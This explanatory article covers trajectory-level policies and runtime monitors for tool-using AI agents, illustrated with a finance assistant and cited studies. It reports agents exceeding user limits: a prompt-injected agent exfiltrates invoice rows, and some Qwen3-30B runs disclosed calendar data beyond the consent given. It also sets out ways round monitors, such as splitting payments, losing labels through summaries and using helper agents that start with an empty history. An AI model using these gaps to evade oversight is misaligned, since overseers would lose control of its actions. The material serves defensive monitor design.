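# Trajectory-level policies for AI agents: enforcing rules over sequences of actions

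## What a trajectory policy is

A trajectory-level policy is a set of rules for whether an AI agent may take each new action, given what it has already done. Ordinary access rules grant or refuse each request without regard to earlier ones. This works less well for agents, which carry out a task through a long series of small actions, because the series can do harm that no single action in it does. Under ordinary rules, an assistant allowed to read the payroll and send email can send the payroll to a stranger.

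### Agents, tool calls and monitors

*Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) defines an AI agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model is usually a large language model (LLM). The tools are functions that fetch information, such as the text of an email, or change something, such as the balance of a bank account. A control program called the harness runs the loop. At each turn, the harness gives the model the user's task and the history so far, and the model either proposes the next tool call or decides that the task is complete (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, *Sapien*, 2026).

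*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines a tool call as a structured request to run a named function with specific parameters, such as a payment function with a supplier, an amount, and a source account. The model writes the request, but nothing happens until the harness runs the function, so a policy can intervene before then.

A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions and their results in one piece of work. Each entry is an event: a request, a response, a denial or an error, with its arguments, time and author. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) also includes the messages between user and assistant, but leaves out the model's internal reasoning, which its monitors neither observe nor constrain. A trajectory policy governs the agent's actions regardless of their cause, so the same spending limit applies whether an attacker tricked the agent into overspending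 or the agent misread an invoice.

A monitor is a component outside the model that receives every proposed action and can stop it. The older term in computer security is "reference monitor". It sits outside the model because the model's own plan is in doubt. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that prompt injection, instructions that an attacker plants in content the agent reads, can override a system prompt. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they become hard to audit once they are spread across many places. The agent must also have no way around the monitor. In the arrangement Brooker describes, the agent's runtime blocks network traffic to anywhere except the gateway where the monitor sits.

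### Authorizing one action at a time

Per-action authorization decides each tool call from that call alone, without regard to earlier ones. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, call it the dominant safeguard for agents. AWS illustrates it with two refund rules in Cedar, its language for authorization policies. In simplified form:

```
permit  process_refund   when  amount < 500
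forbid  process_refund   when  order_date + 90 days < now
```

Cedar refuses any request that no permit rule covers, and a forbid rule overrides a permit. A $300 refund on a ten-day-old order goes through because a permit rule covers it and no forbid rule applies. The same refund on a four-month-old order fails because the forbid rule applies, and a $700 refund fails because no permit rule covers it. Evaluating the rules in a different sequence doesn't change the result. AWS considers this predictability a strength because it lets software prove facts about a whole set of policies, such as that one rule contradicts another.

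The second rule uses the current date, which is a fact about the present and requires no memory of earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for its newer history-based rules, distinguishes conditions on the current time from conditions on history. The order date is less reliable because the model supplies it as an input to the tool, and a rule confined to the single call can't compare it with an earlier database lookup.

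Brooker gives the example of a policy that forbids refunds above the purchase price and allows only one refund per order. His sample rule checks who is asking and whether the amount is under $500. A rule of that form cannot count refunds, because the second refund on an order may look exactly like the first. Development teams want many rules that depend on earlier actions. InfoQ (2026) lists approval before an action, a cap on a running total, and a ban on contacting outside parties after the agent has accessed confidential data.

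### Adding state

A stateful policy supplies the missing memory. It has a starting state *s*₀, a function *δ* that updates the state with each event, and an invariant *I*, a condition that must hold after every action. When the agent requests action *a* in state *s*, the monitor computes

*s′* = *δ*(*s*, *a*)

and checks *I*(*s′*). If the invariant holds, the action goes ahead and *s′* becomes the current state. If it fails, the monitor refuses the action and keeps *s*. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, set out this scheme for agents as a cycle of intercepting a call, evaluating the state it would produce, and committing or discarding that state.

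The guarantee follows by induction. The invariant holds at the start, and no request that would break it takes effect, so it holds after every request the monitor allows. Responses also update the state, since a read may return confidential data, but by then the action has already happened and the monitor can't refuse it. The policy therefore needs an invariant that only requests can break. The guarantee covers the monitor's state, and it covers the world only as far as *δ* correctly describes what the actions do.

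*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three shell commands. An agent may upload a status report to an outside site, but a sensitive inventory file must stay inside. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. This example fits the formula if the state holds the report file's label (public or sensitive) and whether any sensitive content has left. The invariant is that no sensitive content has left.

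| Call | State before | State the call would produce | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | report public, nothing leaked | report public, nothing leaked | allow |
| 2. Copy the inventory into the report | report public, nothing leaked | report sensitive, nothing leaked | allow |
| 3. Upload the report | report sensitive, nothing leaked | report sensitive, content leaked | refuse |

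The first and third commands are identical, so no per-action rule could allow one and refuse the other. Tether's rule tests the file's label just before the upload instead of a projected state after it, which gives the same result here. The agent cannot avoid the rule by copying the inventory to a temporary file first, because each copy keeps the label.

After the refusal, the state is still "report sensitive, nothing leaked". Sistla and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to prove that a refused action never changes the security state in their system, so an agent cannot loosen a label or gain a privilege through failed attempts. The trajectory does change, because the refusal is itself an event. AWS's service, for instance, records a refused action as an error and a completed one as a response.

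The state is a summary of the trajectory, and the policy treats two histories that lead to the same state as equivalent. The state could be the whole trajectory, but a daily spending limit needs only one number, the amount spent so far that day.

### The Chinese Wall and security automata

Policies with this kind of memory are older than AI agents. In financial firms, a market analyst who knows one client's plans must not advise that client's competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a mathematical model. The model groups files by company and puts competing companies in the same conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any file. After opening a file on Oil Company-A, the analyst may still open files on Bank-A, which belongs to another class, but the system will refuse any request for Oil Company-B. If the analyst had opened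 a file on Oil Company-B first, the system would refuse requests for Oil Company-A instead.

The state here is a matrix *N* with a row for each person and a column for each file. Every cell starts as false, and *N*(*u*, *r*) becomes true when the system grants person *u* access to file *r*. Brewer and Nash contrasted this with the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military scheme of the time, in which fixed clearances determine who can read what. If an analyst falls ill and management wants a colleague to take over a client, whether that is safe depends on which files the colleague has already opened, which Bell-LaPadula does not record.

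They also noticed that checking one person's history is not enough to prevent leaks. An analyst with access to Oil Company-A and Bank-A could copy oil data into the bank's files, where a second analyst, who works on Oil Company-B and the same bank, could read it. A further rule on writing prevents this. Information may still move freely if someone has disguised it so that readers cannot identify the company, which is similar to "release" in later data-protection rules for agents.

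*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave such policies a general form, the security automaton. It consists of a set of states, one or more starting states, a set of input symbols that stand for the program's steps, and a transition function that gives the next states for each state and symbol. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and feeds it each step before the step happens. The monitor allows the step if the automaton has a transition for it and ends the program otherwise.

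Schneider's first example forbids sending a message after reading a file, and it needs only two states. In the "no file read" state, every step has a transition, and reading a file leads to the "file read" state, where sending has no transition. The transition function serves as *δ*, and a step with no transition would break the invariant. For policies with too many states to draw, Schneider stores the state in variables. Several automata can also run side by side, with the monitor rejecting a step if any of them rejects it, so an organisation can write its rules separately and enforce them together.

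He also warns that the automaton works only if its "send" symbol covers every way of sending, and a program may have many, some of them obscure. This warning applies even more to agents, because an agent with a command line can run a single Python script that reads files and opens network connections, none of which is visible in the command itself.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider also asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a run and stop it. He identified three requirements. The monitor sees only the current run, so whether a run complies must depend on that run alone. The monitor must reject a partial run as soon as it violates the policy, even if a later step would correct the violation, because the run might end before that step. So if a partial run *τ* violates the policy, every continuation *τσ* must violate it too. The monitor also has to act after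 a finite number of steps, so every run that violates the policy must have a finite beginning that already violates it.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, meaning that a violation can be identified at a definite point in a single run and nothing later can repair it. A monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only safety properties. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies this idea to tool calls. Its monitor allows each successive prefix of the trajectory until one permanently violates a contract, and blocks at that point.

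Schneider uses a payment example to show what a monitor can and cannot enforce. A monitor can enforce the rule that, once a customer has paid, the seller does nothing except deliver the service. It cannot enforce the rule that a customer who pays will get the service, because the seller can stop, and at any point in the run, delivery could still come later. Tiffany and colleagues accept the same limit for their agent monitor. If injected text causes an agent to abandon its task, the agent makes no unauthorized call, so the monitor has nothing to refuse.

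The result runs in one direction only, because monitors cannot enforce every safety property. For example, the rule "Nobody waits more than sixty seconds for this file" is violated at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent the violation by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. It can enforce a limit of sixty program steps instead. Agent monitors usually refuse the offending call and let the agent continue. On Schneider's analysis, this does not let them enforce any more policies than stopping the agent would, though a monitor that can insert its own corrective actions may be able to enforce more.

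If the policy an organisation wants is not a safety property, it can enforce a stricter one that is. Full secrecy is the standard example. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. Secrecy is therefore a relational property, meaning that it takes two or more runs to judge. "No sending after reading" is a workable substitute, but it also blocks harmless messages. A policy that forbids every action satisfies any safety rule, so strictness alone is a poor measure of how good a policy is.

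### A finance assistant with five rules

Take an agent that works as a company's finance assistant. It reads invoices and ledgers, pays suppliers and writes emails. It can also start helper agents for parts of a job and schedule tasks for later. The company sets five rules:

1. Payments total at most $5,000 a day.
2. Each payment needs prior approval of that same invoice.
3. Nothing goes outside the company after the assistant has read confidential data, unless an authorized release permits it.
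4. A helper agent never has more authority or money than its parent has left.
5. No unapproved lasting effect, such as a scheduled job or a new credential, remains when the task ends.

For the first rule, the state is the day's total, which starts at zero. The update adds the amount of each payment, and the invariant is that the total does not exceed $5,000. Payments of $2,000 and $2,500 bring the total to $4,500. A request for $900 would make it $5,400, so the monitor refuses and the total stays at $4,500. The monitor allows a later request for $400, which brings the total to $4,900. If it had added the refused $900 to the total, it would have blocked the $400 as well. A limit of $3,000 on each payment would have allowed all four payments, which add up to $5,800.

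The second rule needs a list of approved invoices. As the company has worded it, one approval could cover two payments of the same invoice, unless the state also records which invoices the assistant has paid. The third rule is Schneider's two-state automaton with a transition back to the first state, the release. It is strict in the way he describes, since once the assistant has opened a confidential ledger, the monitor will refuse even a note to a supplier about a delivery date until the release. The fourth rule compares two agents, so the monitor needs a single state that covers both. Similarly, Brewer and Nash could not protect the oil companies by looking at one analyst at a time.

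Rules 1 to 4 are safety properties as written. Rule 5 is harder to enforce because it lets the assistant create a temporary credential without approval, provided the credential is gone by the end of the run. A monitor that can only stop a run cannot enforce this condition, because the assistant may crash or give up before removing the credential, and stopping it leaves the credential in place. By Schneider's argument, such a monitor has to block the creation of the credential unless someone has already approved it. This is stricter than the company's rule because it also blocks unapproved temporary credentials that the assistant would have removed itself.

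## Why approving each action separately is not enough

Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile its supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to its outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent has permission to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A check of this request alone would therefore approve it, and the auditor would receive the raw rows.

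*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local violations from cumulative ones. A local violation is evident from the call and its arguments, as when an agent tries to send money to a prohibited recipient. A monitor can recognise a cumulative violation only by relating the request to earlier events. Per-action authorization can stop local violations but not cumulative ones, however well its rules are written.

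### One request, two histories

If the agent had put only the totals into report.csv, it would have made exactly the same request, and the right decision would have been to allow it. After the harmful sequence of actions, the right decision is to refuse it. A per-action rule depends only on the request, so it gives the same answer in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

It makes no difference whether *f*'s answer comes from a line of Cedar, a large language model or a person clicking a button. Randomizing the decision doesn't help either, because a rule that allows *r* with probability *p* is wrong with probability 1 − *p* after *h*₁ and with probability *p* after *h*₂, and these add up to 1.

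By the same reasoning, per-action authorization is enough when the right answer to each request doesn't depend on earlier actions. A ban on paying a particular supplier meets this condition, but a daily spending cap doesn't.

A filter that opened report.csv, rather than checking only the request, might recognise the raw rows. This works only if the contents reveal the violation. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that a content filter can find a social security number in an email but can't detect that the agent sent the email after reading confidential deal data. Similarly, the payment that breaks a daily cap may be for an ordinary invoice, so its contents often don't show the violation.

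Brewer and Nash ran into the same problem when they tried to express the Chinese Wall with the fixed labels of the Bell-LaPadula model. The labels could keep analysts from accessing competing companies or let them choose their clients, but not both. Their example has nine companies in three classes of competitors, so there are 27 ways to pick one company from each class. An administrator could assign each analyst one of these combinations at the start, but then the analysts couldn't choose their clients. Giving every analyst access to all nine companies restores that choice but also lets an analyst access competing companies.

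Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four inputs: the agent's identity, its path so far, the action it proposes, and a shared record covering all of the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. The paper has no experiments, but it lists eight sample policies. Three, including a limit on operating hours, need no history, and an organisation can check them before the task starts. The other five depend on the agent's path so far.

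### Human approval of single steps

Many organisations have a person approve an agent's important actions. The same argument applies to that person if the prompt shows only the next step. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, 20 on each of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer could see | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved |
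|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55%) | 110 of 120 |
| The exact arguments as well | 52 of 120 (43%) | 108 of 120 |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 39 of 120 (33%) | 105 of 120 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 29 of 120 (24%) | 103 of 120 |

Reviewers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more of the history, but the table doesn't isolate the history's effect. The third interface added the user's restriction along with the log, and some of the unsafe requests were local violations that a careful reviewer could catch from the call alone. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

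Reviewing a full log is also hard work. The median decision took 39 seconds with the log and 16 seconds with the short description, and reviewers with the log still approved a third of the unsafe requests. They had all the facts, but they had to work out for themselves which earlier steps mattered. A monitor that keeps state does this as the events happen.

### Tighter limits on each action

The obvious reply is to keep per-action rules and make them stricter. If the worry is that many small payments add up, the company can lower the limit on each one. Take the finance assistant with its cap of $5,000 a day, and assume that it makes up to 50 payments a day. A fixed limit *L* on each payment guarantees the cap only if 50 payments of *L* stay within it:

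50 × *L* ≤ $5,000, so *L* ≤ $100.

A limit of $100 blocks most ordinary invoices. On the day described earlier, the assistant asked to make payments of $2,000, $2,500, $900 and $400, and the right decision was to refuse only the $900 payment.

| Limit per payment | Most that 50 payments can total | Effect on the four payments |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5,000 | refuses all four |
| $500 | $25,000 | allows only the $400 |
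| $3,000 | $150,000 | allows all four |

No other limit does better, because any limit high enough for the $2,500 invoice also lets the $900 one through. The $100 limit also leaves most of the budget unused, since on a day with three invoices the assistant could spend at most $300 of its $5,000.

The calculation also assumes no more than 50 payments. A per-action rule can't count payments, so it can't stop the fifty-first. Enforcing the count requires a separate mechanism that keeps state. If nothing limits the number of payments, no fixed per-payment limit above zero guarantees the cap. A low limit also gives the agent a reason to split payments. It could settle the $900 invoice with nine payments of $100, and each one would pass.

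Stricter rules block even more legitimate work when the risk lies in a combination of different actions. To guarantee that nothing leaves the company after the assistant has read confidential data, a per-action policy has to forbid either reading confidential data or writing to outsiders. The finance assistant needs to read ledgers and email suppliers, so either ban would stop it from doing its job.

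Sometimes the person writing a rule doesn't yet know the right limit. Tiffany and colleagues note that for the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the right recipient and amount are known only after the agent has read the transaction history.

### When the resource keeps the state

A rule that checks one action at a time can still be enough if the resource the agent acts on exposes a fact that sums up the relevant history. The rule can use that fact when it checks the action, just as AWS's refund rule uses the current date, so it needs no memory of its own.

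An account balance is such a fact. Suppose the company gives the assistant its own bank account, brings the balance to exactly $5,000 each morning, and allows no overdraft. The balance then equals what remains of the day's budget, so the rule "the amount must not exceed the balance" enforces the cap. It would allow the $2,000, the $2,500 and the $400 and refuse the $900. Similarly, if the order system marks an order as refunded, it can refuse a second refund without any record of what the agent did.

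This works under three conditions. First, the resource has to reflect every action that counts and nothing else. If the assistant can also pay with a company card, those payments don't reduce the balance. If a supplier returns money to the account, the balance goes up and the assistant can pay out more than $5,000 that day. Second, the value has to come from the resource itself rather than from the model, which supplies the order date in AWS's refund rule.

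The third condition is that the value is still correct when the action takes effect. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit from different accounts. The application looks up the team's spending and attaches it to each request. Both requests show 9 credits spent, so both transfers are allowed, and the team ends up spending 11. Each decision was correct for the figure it used, but the first transfer made that figure out of date before the second went through.

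If a single database holds both the money and the running total, it can avoid the problem by checking the limit and making the payment in one indivisible transaction. Peng and Wu accept that this is correct but object that it makes the limit part of the tool's trusted code. Changing the policy may then mean changing that code, and reviewers can't read the rule separately. These drawbacks may be acceptable for one stable rule over one resource.

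The exception doesn't cover every rule. An email server has no record of which ledgers the assistant has opened, so a monitor has to record that history as it happens.

### What a monitor has to observe

Different violations call for different records. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and colleagues work out which ones. They study what they call compositional authorization failures, in which every action passes its own check and the result still breaks the overall policy. Their policy covers five concerns:

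- **Intent:** the agent's actions stay within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what the agent discloses depends only on information that it may use for that purpose.
- **Provenance:** outputs don't come from untrusted sources, or from other domains, in ways the policy forbids.
- **Consent:** disclosures stay within what the user agreed to, both one by one and in total.
- **Delegation:** the agent uses authority that someone has passed to it only after a fresh check that it still applies.

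One example is a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free or busy. Limiting the purpose for which it uses calendar data means it may choose which times to offer based on whether a slot is free, but not on why a slot is busy.

There are eight kinds of failure, including two each for purpose, provenance and consent. Pandey and colleagues then arrange monitors in levels. Each level adds something the monitor can observe, and each level above the lowest lets it detect one more kind of failure.

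| Rung | What the monitor can newly observe | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | nothing beyond a black box | none of the eight |
| P1 | an approximation of the user's intent | actions outside the task |
| P2 | data labels and a label for the purpose | disclosures whose labels don't fit the purpose |
| P3 | a graph of where data came from | outputs that trace back to a forbidden source |
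| P4 | consent for each action | a single disclosure outside the consent |
| P5 | delegated authority and its rechecks | use of delegated authority without a recheck |
| P5+ | running records of intent and consent | disclosures that exceed the consent only in total |
| P6 | transfers of data between domains | labelled data reaching a forbidden output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | other runs of the same agent | disclosures that depend on information outside the purpose |

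The step from P4 to P5+ matters for the same reason as in the spending cap example. A monitor at P4 can check whether the user consented to each disclosure, but it can't add the disclosures up. A monitor at P5+ keeps a running record, so it can check the total. P7 is different in kind because the violation is a relational property, which depends on more than one run. Pandey and colleagues prove that no monitor limited to one run can detect it without also raising false alarms.

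They filled in the ladder by using a solver to search small models for sequences that could get past each rung. An exhaustive search gave the same result for every entry. They acknowledge that the number and order of the middle rungs depend on how they divided up the failures. The ladder is best read as a list of what to record for each kind of rule. A team that doesn't use delegation, for instance, does not need P5.

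They also placed six published safeguards on the ladder. Human approval of each tool call sits at P0 and detects none of the eight failures. Task Shield, which checks each action against the user's task, sits at P1 and detects one. RTBAS, which tracks where data came from, sits at P3 and detects three. CaMeL, which follows the flow of data and control through a task, sits at P5 and detects five. Fides and SAFEFLOW, which label data by confidentiality and trustworthiness, sit at P6 and detect seven. By this reading, only Fides and SAFEFLOW would detect disclosures that are acceptable individually but excessive in total.

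Pandey and colleagues placed each safeguard according to its published design, without running any code. They gave each one the highest rung that its design could support, so the counts are upper limits, and a bug in an implementation could lower them. The zero for human approval means that a person who can see only the current action can't detect these failures reliably, though some people will still refuse on suspicion. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with only a short description refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests, but they also refused 10 harmless ones.

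### Tests with running agents

Pandey and colleagues used a calendar task to test whether agents actually commit such failures. The user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure, which the agent could exceed through a series of disclosures that were each permitted. Qwen3-30B, an open-weights model, attempted the task 60 times under each of three conditions: with no guard, with a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, and with a guard that tracked the total disclosure and blocked any action once the total went over the limit. They repeated the test with Gemma-4.

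| Guard | Qwen3-30B runs that disclosed too much | Gemma-4 runs that disclosed too much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Tracks total disclosure | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Without a guard, Qwen3-30B went over the limit in 37% of runs (95% interval 26% to 49%). The purpose check made no measurable difference, but the test was too small to rule out an effect. The interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer failures to 13 points more. A weak effect would make sense, because each disclosure on its own was within the purpose.

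The guard that tracked the total also ran on two sets of 60 harmless runs and blocked none. With only 60 runs in each set, the true rate of false refusals for each could still be as high as 4.9%.

The zero in the last row for Qwen3-30B is close to what the design guarantees, because the failure consists of going over a limit and the guard refuses any action once the total is over that limit. The result shows that the guard worked as intended, which is all Pandey and colleagues claim. The 22 failures without a guard are more informative because they show that a working agent can break a cumulative limit even when each action passes its check.

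The task is synthetic, and a program can measure its consent limit. In an ordinary office, deciding how much a message discloses may be the hardest part. The failure rate is also specific to this model and task. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, and in a separate audit Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within a narrow consent in all ten runs, though ten runs can't rule out a failure rate of up to 26%. The experiment supports tracking the total where a total matters, but an organisation can't use it to predict how often its own agents will exceed a limit.

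Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor on a wider range of tasks, covering email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. The monitor records what the agent does and which files came from which data. They ran two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on 24 attack scenarios and a harmless version of each. When the monitor could block actions, attack runs that ended in an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 for Llama and from 58 to 7 of 120 for Qwen. Each model completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

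Removing parts of the monitor showed which ones mattered. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 scripted cumulative violations. It caught 48 without its record of which data each file came from, and 16 without its cumulative state. The 80 cases are five variants each of 16 scenarios, so they are less varied than 80 separate scenarios would be, but the drop from 69 to 16 is still large.

The monitor depends on a complete record. When Hossain and colleagues withheld part of the event data, it caught 51 of the 80 violations. The agent also completed a smaller share of the harmless runs, 77%, because the monitor blocks any action whose history it can't establish.

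## Turning a written policy into invariants, events and state

Most company rules start out as prose written for human staff. Before a monitor can enforce a rule, a team has to decide what condition the rule sets, which events are relevant to it, and what information the monitor must store between events.

### Splitting and sorting the rules

A single clause in a policy document often contains several rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that translates such documents into Dogwood, AWS's language for history-based rules. The tool first splits each clause into rules that a monitor can enforce separately. For example, a clause that allows refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC and only up to $2,500 contains one condition on the time and another on the amount.

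Some sentences in the policy have to be dropped because the monitor can only allow or refuse a call. A duty to act in the customer's best financial interest doesn't name any action to refuse. A duty to redact social security numbers before storing a note would require the monitor to change the call. Often a similar rule can be enforced instead, such as refusing any call that would store a note containing a social security number. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that must close every window more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. The software around the assistant reads the window positions and tells it which ones to close. A monitor that can only refuse could instead block the call to turn on the air conditioning while any window is more than 20% open.

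AWS also leaves out two rules that Dogwood can't enforce. One bans wire transfers at weekends, but Dogwood can't look up the day of the week. The other sets a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions, but Dogwood's monitor tracks only one session at a time. A different monitor, with a calendar and state shared across sessions, could enforce both.

The remaining rules need exact wording. AWS advises policy authors to state whether a rule concerns attempts or successes, what time window it covers, whose actions count, and what the threshold is. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three from one account. The finance assistant's cap of $5,000 a day is also ambiguous. If a day is a calendar day, the assistant can pay $4,900 at 23:00 and another $4,900 at 01:00, but if it is any 24-hour period, the monitor refuses the second payment. The examples below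 use the calendar day.

The team can now sort the rules by form.

| Form | Example | Smallest state | Safety property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before B | verify the caller's identity for an account in the 15 minutes before a transfer from it | time of the last successful check for each account | yes |
| Never B after A | no outside email after a confidential read | one bit | yes |
| Count or sum under a limit | at most three refunds per account in any hour | times of recent refunds for each account | yes |
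| Argument matches an earlier result | transfer only to an account that a lookup returned | set of returned account numbers | yes |
| Two steps by different people | whoever enters an invoice may not approve it | who entered each invoice | yes |
| Done by the end | remove the temporary credential | list of credentials still to remove | no |

In every form but the last, one definite request breaks the rule, such as the fourth refund within an hour.

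Rules that require different people to act are harder to enforce than they look. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that counting approvals can't show that different people gave them. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a walkthrough for a private bank, shows another obstacle. The service identifies a session by its ID and the user's identity, so two people's requests go into separate histories. One way around this is for the approval tool to return the approver's name, which the monitor can compare with the name of the person who entered the invoice.

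A relational property fits none of the six forms. Pandey and colleagues discuss one example, a rule about why a calendar slot is busy.

### Rules about the end of a task

If a policy requires an agent to eventually remove a temporary credential, an unfinished run can't violate that requirement, because the agent could still remove the credential later. The monitor that Tiffany and colleagues built allows a call if the history plus that call could still grow into a sequence that the policy permits, so it can't refuse a call merely because a final step is outstanding.

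A deadline turns such a duty into a safety property. If the assistant must remove the credential within ten minutes, the run violates the rule once ten minutes have passed and the credential is still there. But as with Schneider's sixty-second limit, the monitor can't prevent the violation by refusing calls, because time passes anyway. A deadline counted in calls is easier to enforce. If the assistant may make at most ten more calls before it removes the credential, the monitor can count them and refuse the eleventh unless it is the removal. The monitor can also treat "finish the task" as a request and refuse it while the credential exists.

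Neither version removes the credential if the assistant crashes, so the rule the monitor can enforce is weaker than the one the company wanted.

Another approach is to check the end condition before the agent acts. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extracts the required actions from the user's prompt and checks the agent's plan against them, since a plan can satisfy every security rule and still fail to do what the user asked. This requires a complete plan. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a check for forbidden and required end conditions, which also receives the whole proposed continuation. Dogwood doesn't yet support "must eventually" rules, but they are planned, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*.

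### Choosing the events

The rules determine what each event must contain. Hossain and colleagues' monitor stores the operation, its actual arguments, the resources involved, the effects it observed, and references to where the data came from. AWS's service stores the caller, the arguments, a request ID and the session, and adds the tool's output if the call succeeds. It sorts events into requests, responses and errors.

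A rule that requires an earlier step usually needs that step to have succeeded, so it should check for a response. In AWS's example of a retail bank, an identity check counts only if the response is for the same account and shows that the caller passed. A limit on attempts should count requests. For a budget, the choice between requests and responses also depends on whether payments can overlap.

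Policy writers can easily pick the wrong event or field. One rule in the AWS walkthrough is meant to cap trades at $60,000 per session, but the printed version adds up a cost field from price lookups, so trades don't raise the total. Another rule is meant to ensure that the client lookup returned the portfolio used in a trade. The printed version compares only the profile IDs that the agent sent in the two calls, so an agent could look up the right client and then trade in someone else's portfolio. AWS acknowledges that its validator can confirm that a rule is well formed and matches the tool schema, but not that it means what its author intended.

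AWS's pages also differ on how the service records a refused call. The retail bank example counts refused calls as requests. According to the AWS documentation, the service records a request event for each authorized request and an error event for each refused one. A team should test this before relying on it, because it determines whether a refused $900 payment counts against the budget. A fault in the tool can also produce an error event, so a rule that locks the agent out after a refusal would also lock it out after a fault.

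### Finding the smallest state

The state must preserve any difference between two histories that could change a later decision, and it can drop everything else. Histories *h*₁ and *h*₂ can share a state if, for every continuation *c*, the policy's decisions throughout *c* are the same after *h*₁ as after *h*₂.

Under a spending cap for each calendar day, payments of $2,000 and $2,500 leave the same amount available as one payment of $4,500, so the monitor only has to store the date and the day's total. Under a cap on any 24-hour period, it has to store the amount and time of each recent payment, because the $2,000 payment stops counting toward the cap before the $2,500 one does. Similarly, one bit is enough to ban all outside email after a confidential read, but if the assistant may still send harmless files, the monitor has to store a label for each file.

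State for agent policies falls mostly into six kinds.

| Kind of state | Data structure | Update | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched resources | set of resource identifiers, with the type of access | add an entry for each read or write | treating two names for one file as two files |
| Data classes | map from each file or message to its label | copy the label along with the data; lower it only on a release | losing the label when the agent summarises the data |
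| Environment crossings | current zone and a list of crossings | add an entry when the target is in another zone | trusting a host name that contains "test" |
| Delegations | tree of agents, with each one's authority and expiry | add a branch when a helper starts; cut it when the authority ends | giving the helper an empty history |
| Budgets | settled total and open reservations | reserve on request; settle when the result is known | freeing the reservation after a timeout |
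| Lasting effects | list of what the agent created, with approvals and expiry dates | add an entry on creation; delete it after a confirmed removal | deleting the entry when the agent only requests removal |

When files combine data from several sources, the map of labels grows into a graph of which data came from where.

### State variables for the finance assistant

The finance assistant's five rules use these variables:

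| Rule | State | What changes it | When the monitor allows a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | `day`, `spent`, `reserved` | a payment request reserves its amount; the result settles or frees it; a new day resets `spent` | `spent + reserved + amount ≤ 5000` |
| Approved invoices | `approved` (invoice, supplier, amount) and `paid` | an approval adds to `approved`; a payment request adds to `paid`; a confirmed failure removes it from `paid` | the payment matches an entry in `approved`, and the invoice is not in `paid` |
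| Confidential data | `exposed`, true or false | a confidential read sets it to true; an authorized release sets it to false | the recipient is inside the company, or `exposed` is false |
| Helper agents | `agents` (parent, authority, money left) | starting a helper moves money from parent to helper | the helper's authority and money are within what the parent has left |
| Lasting effects | `effects_approved`, `effects_live` | approvals, creations and confirmed removals | the new effect is in `effects_approved` |

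The `approved` list includes the supplier and amount because otherwise the assistant could get approval for a $400 invoice and pay $4,000 against it. The `paid` list prevents a second payment of the same invoice, which the company's wording did not rule out.

The rules also affect one another. Helpers' payments count towards the daily cap, so all the agents must share `spent` and `reserved`. If `exposed` is true for the parent, it must also be true for any helper the parent then starts. Otherwise the assistant could read a confidential ledger, put the figures in a helper's instructions, and have the helper email them to a supplier.

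The `effects_live` list is there so that someone can find and remove whatever remains after a crash. The approvals are enough for the monitor to decide whether the assistant may create a scheduled job.

### Keeping a full log or a running summary

Kaptein and colleagues recommend keeping a few running values for each task, such as the highest data sensitivity so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps. These values take the same short time to update however long the task has run, and they contain all the history needed to evaluate the paper's eight sample policies. In Dogwood, by contrast, the time to evaluate a rule can depend on the length of the event log, according to InfoQ.

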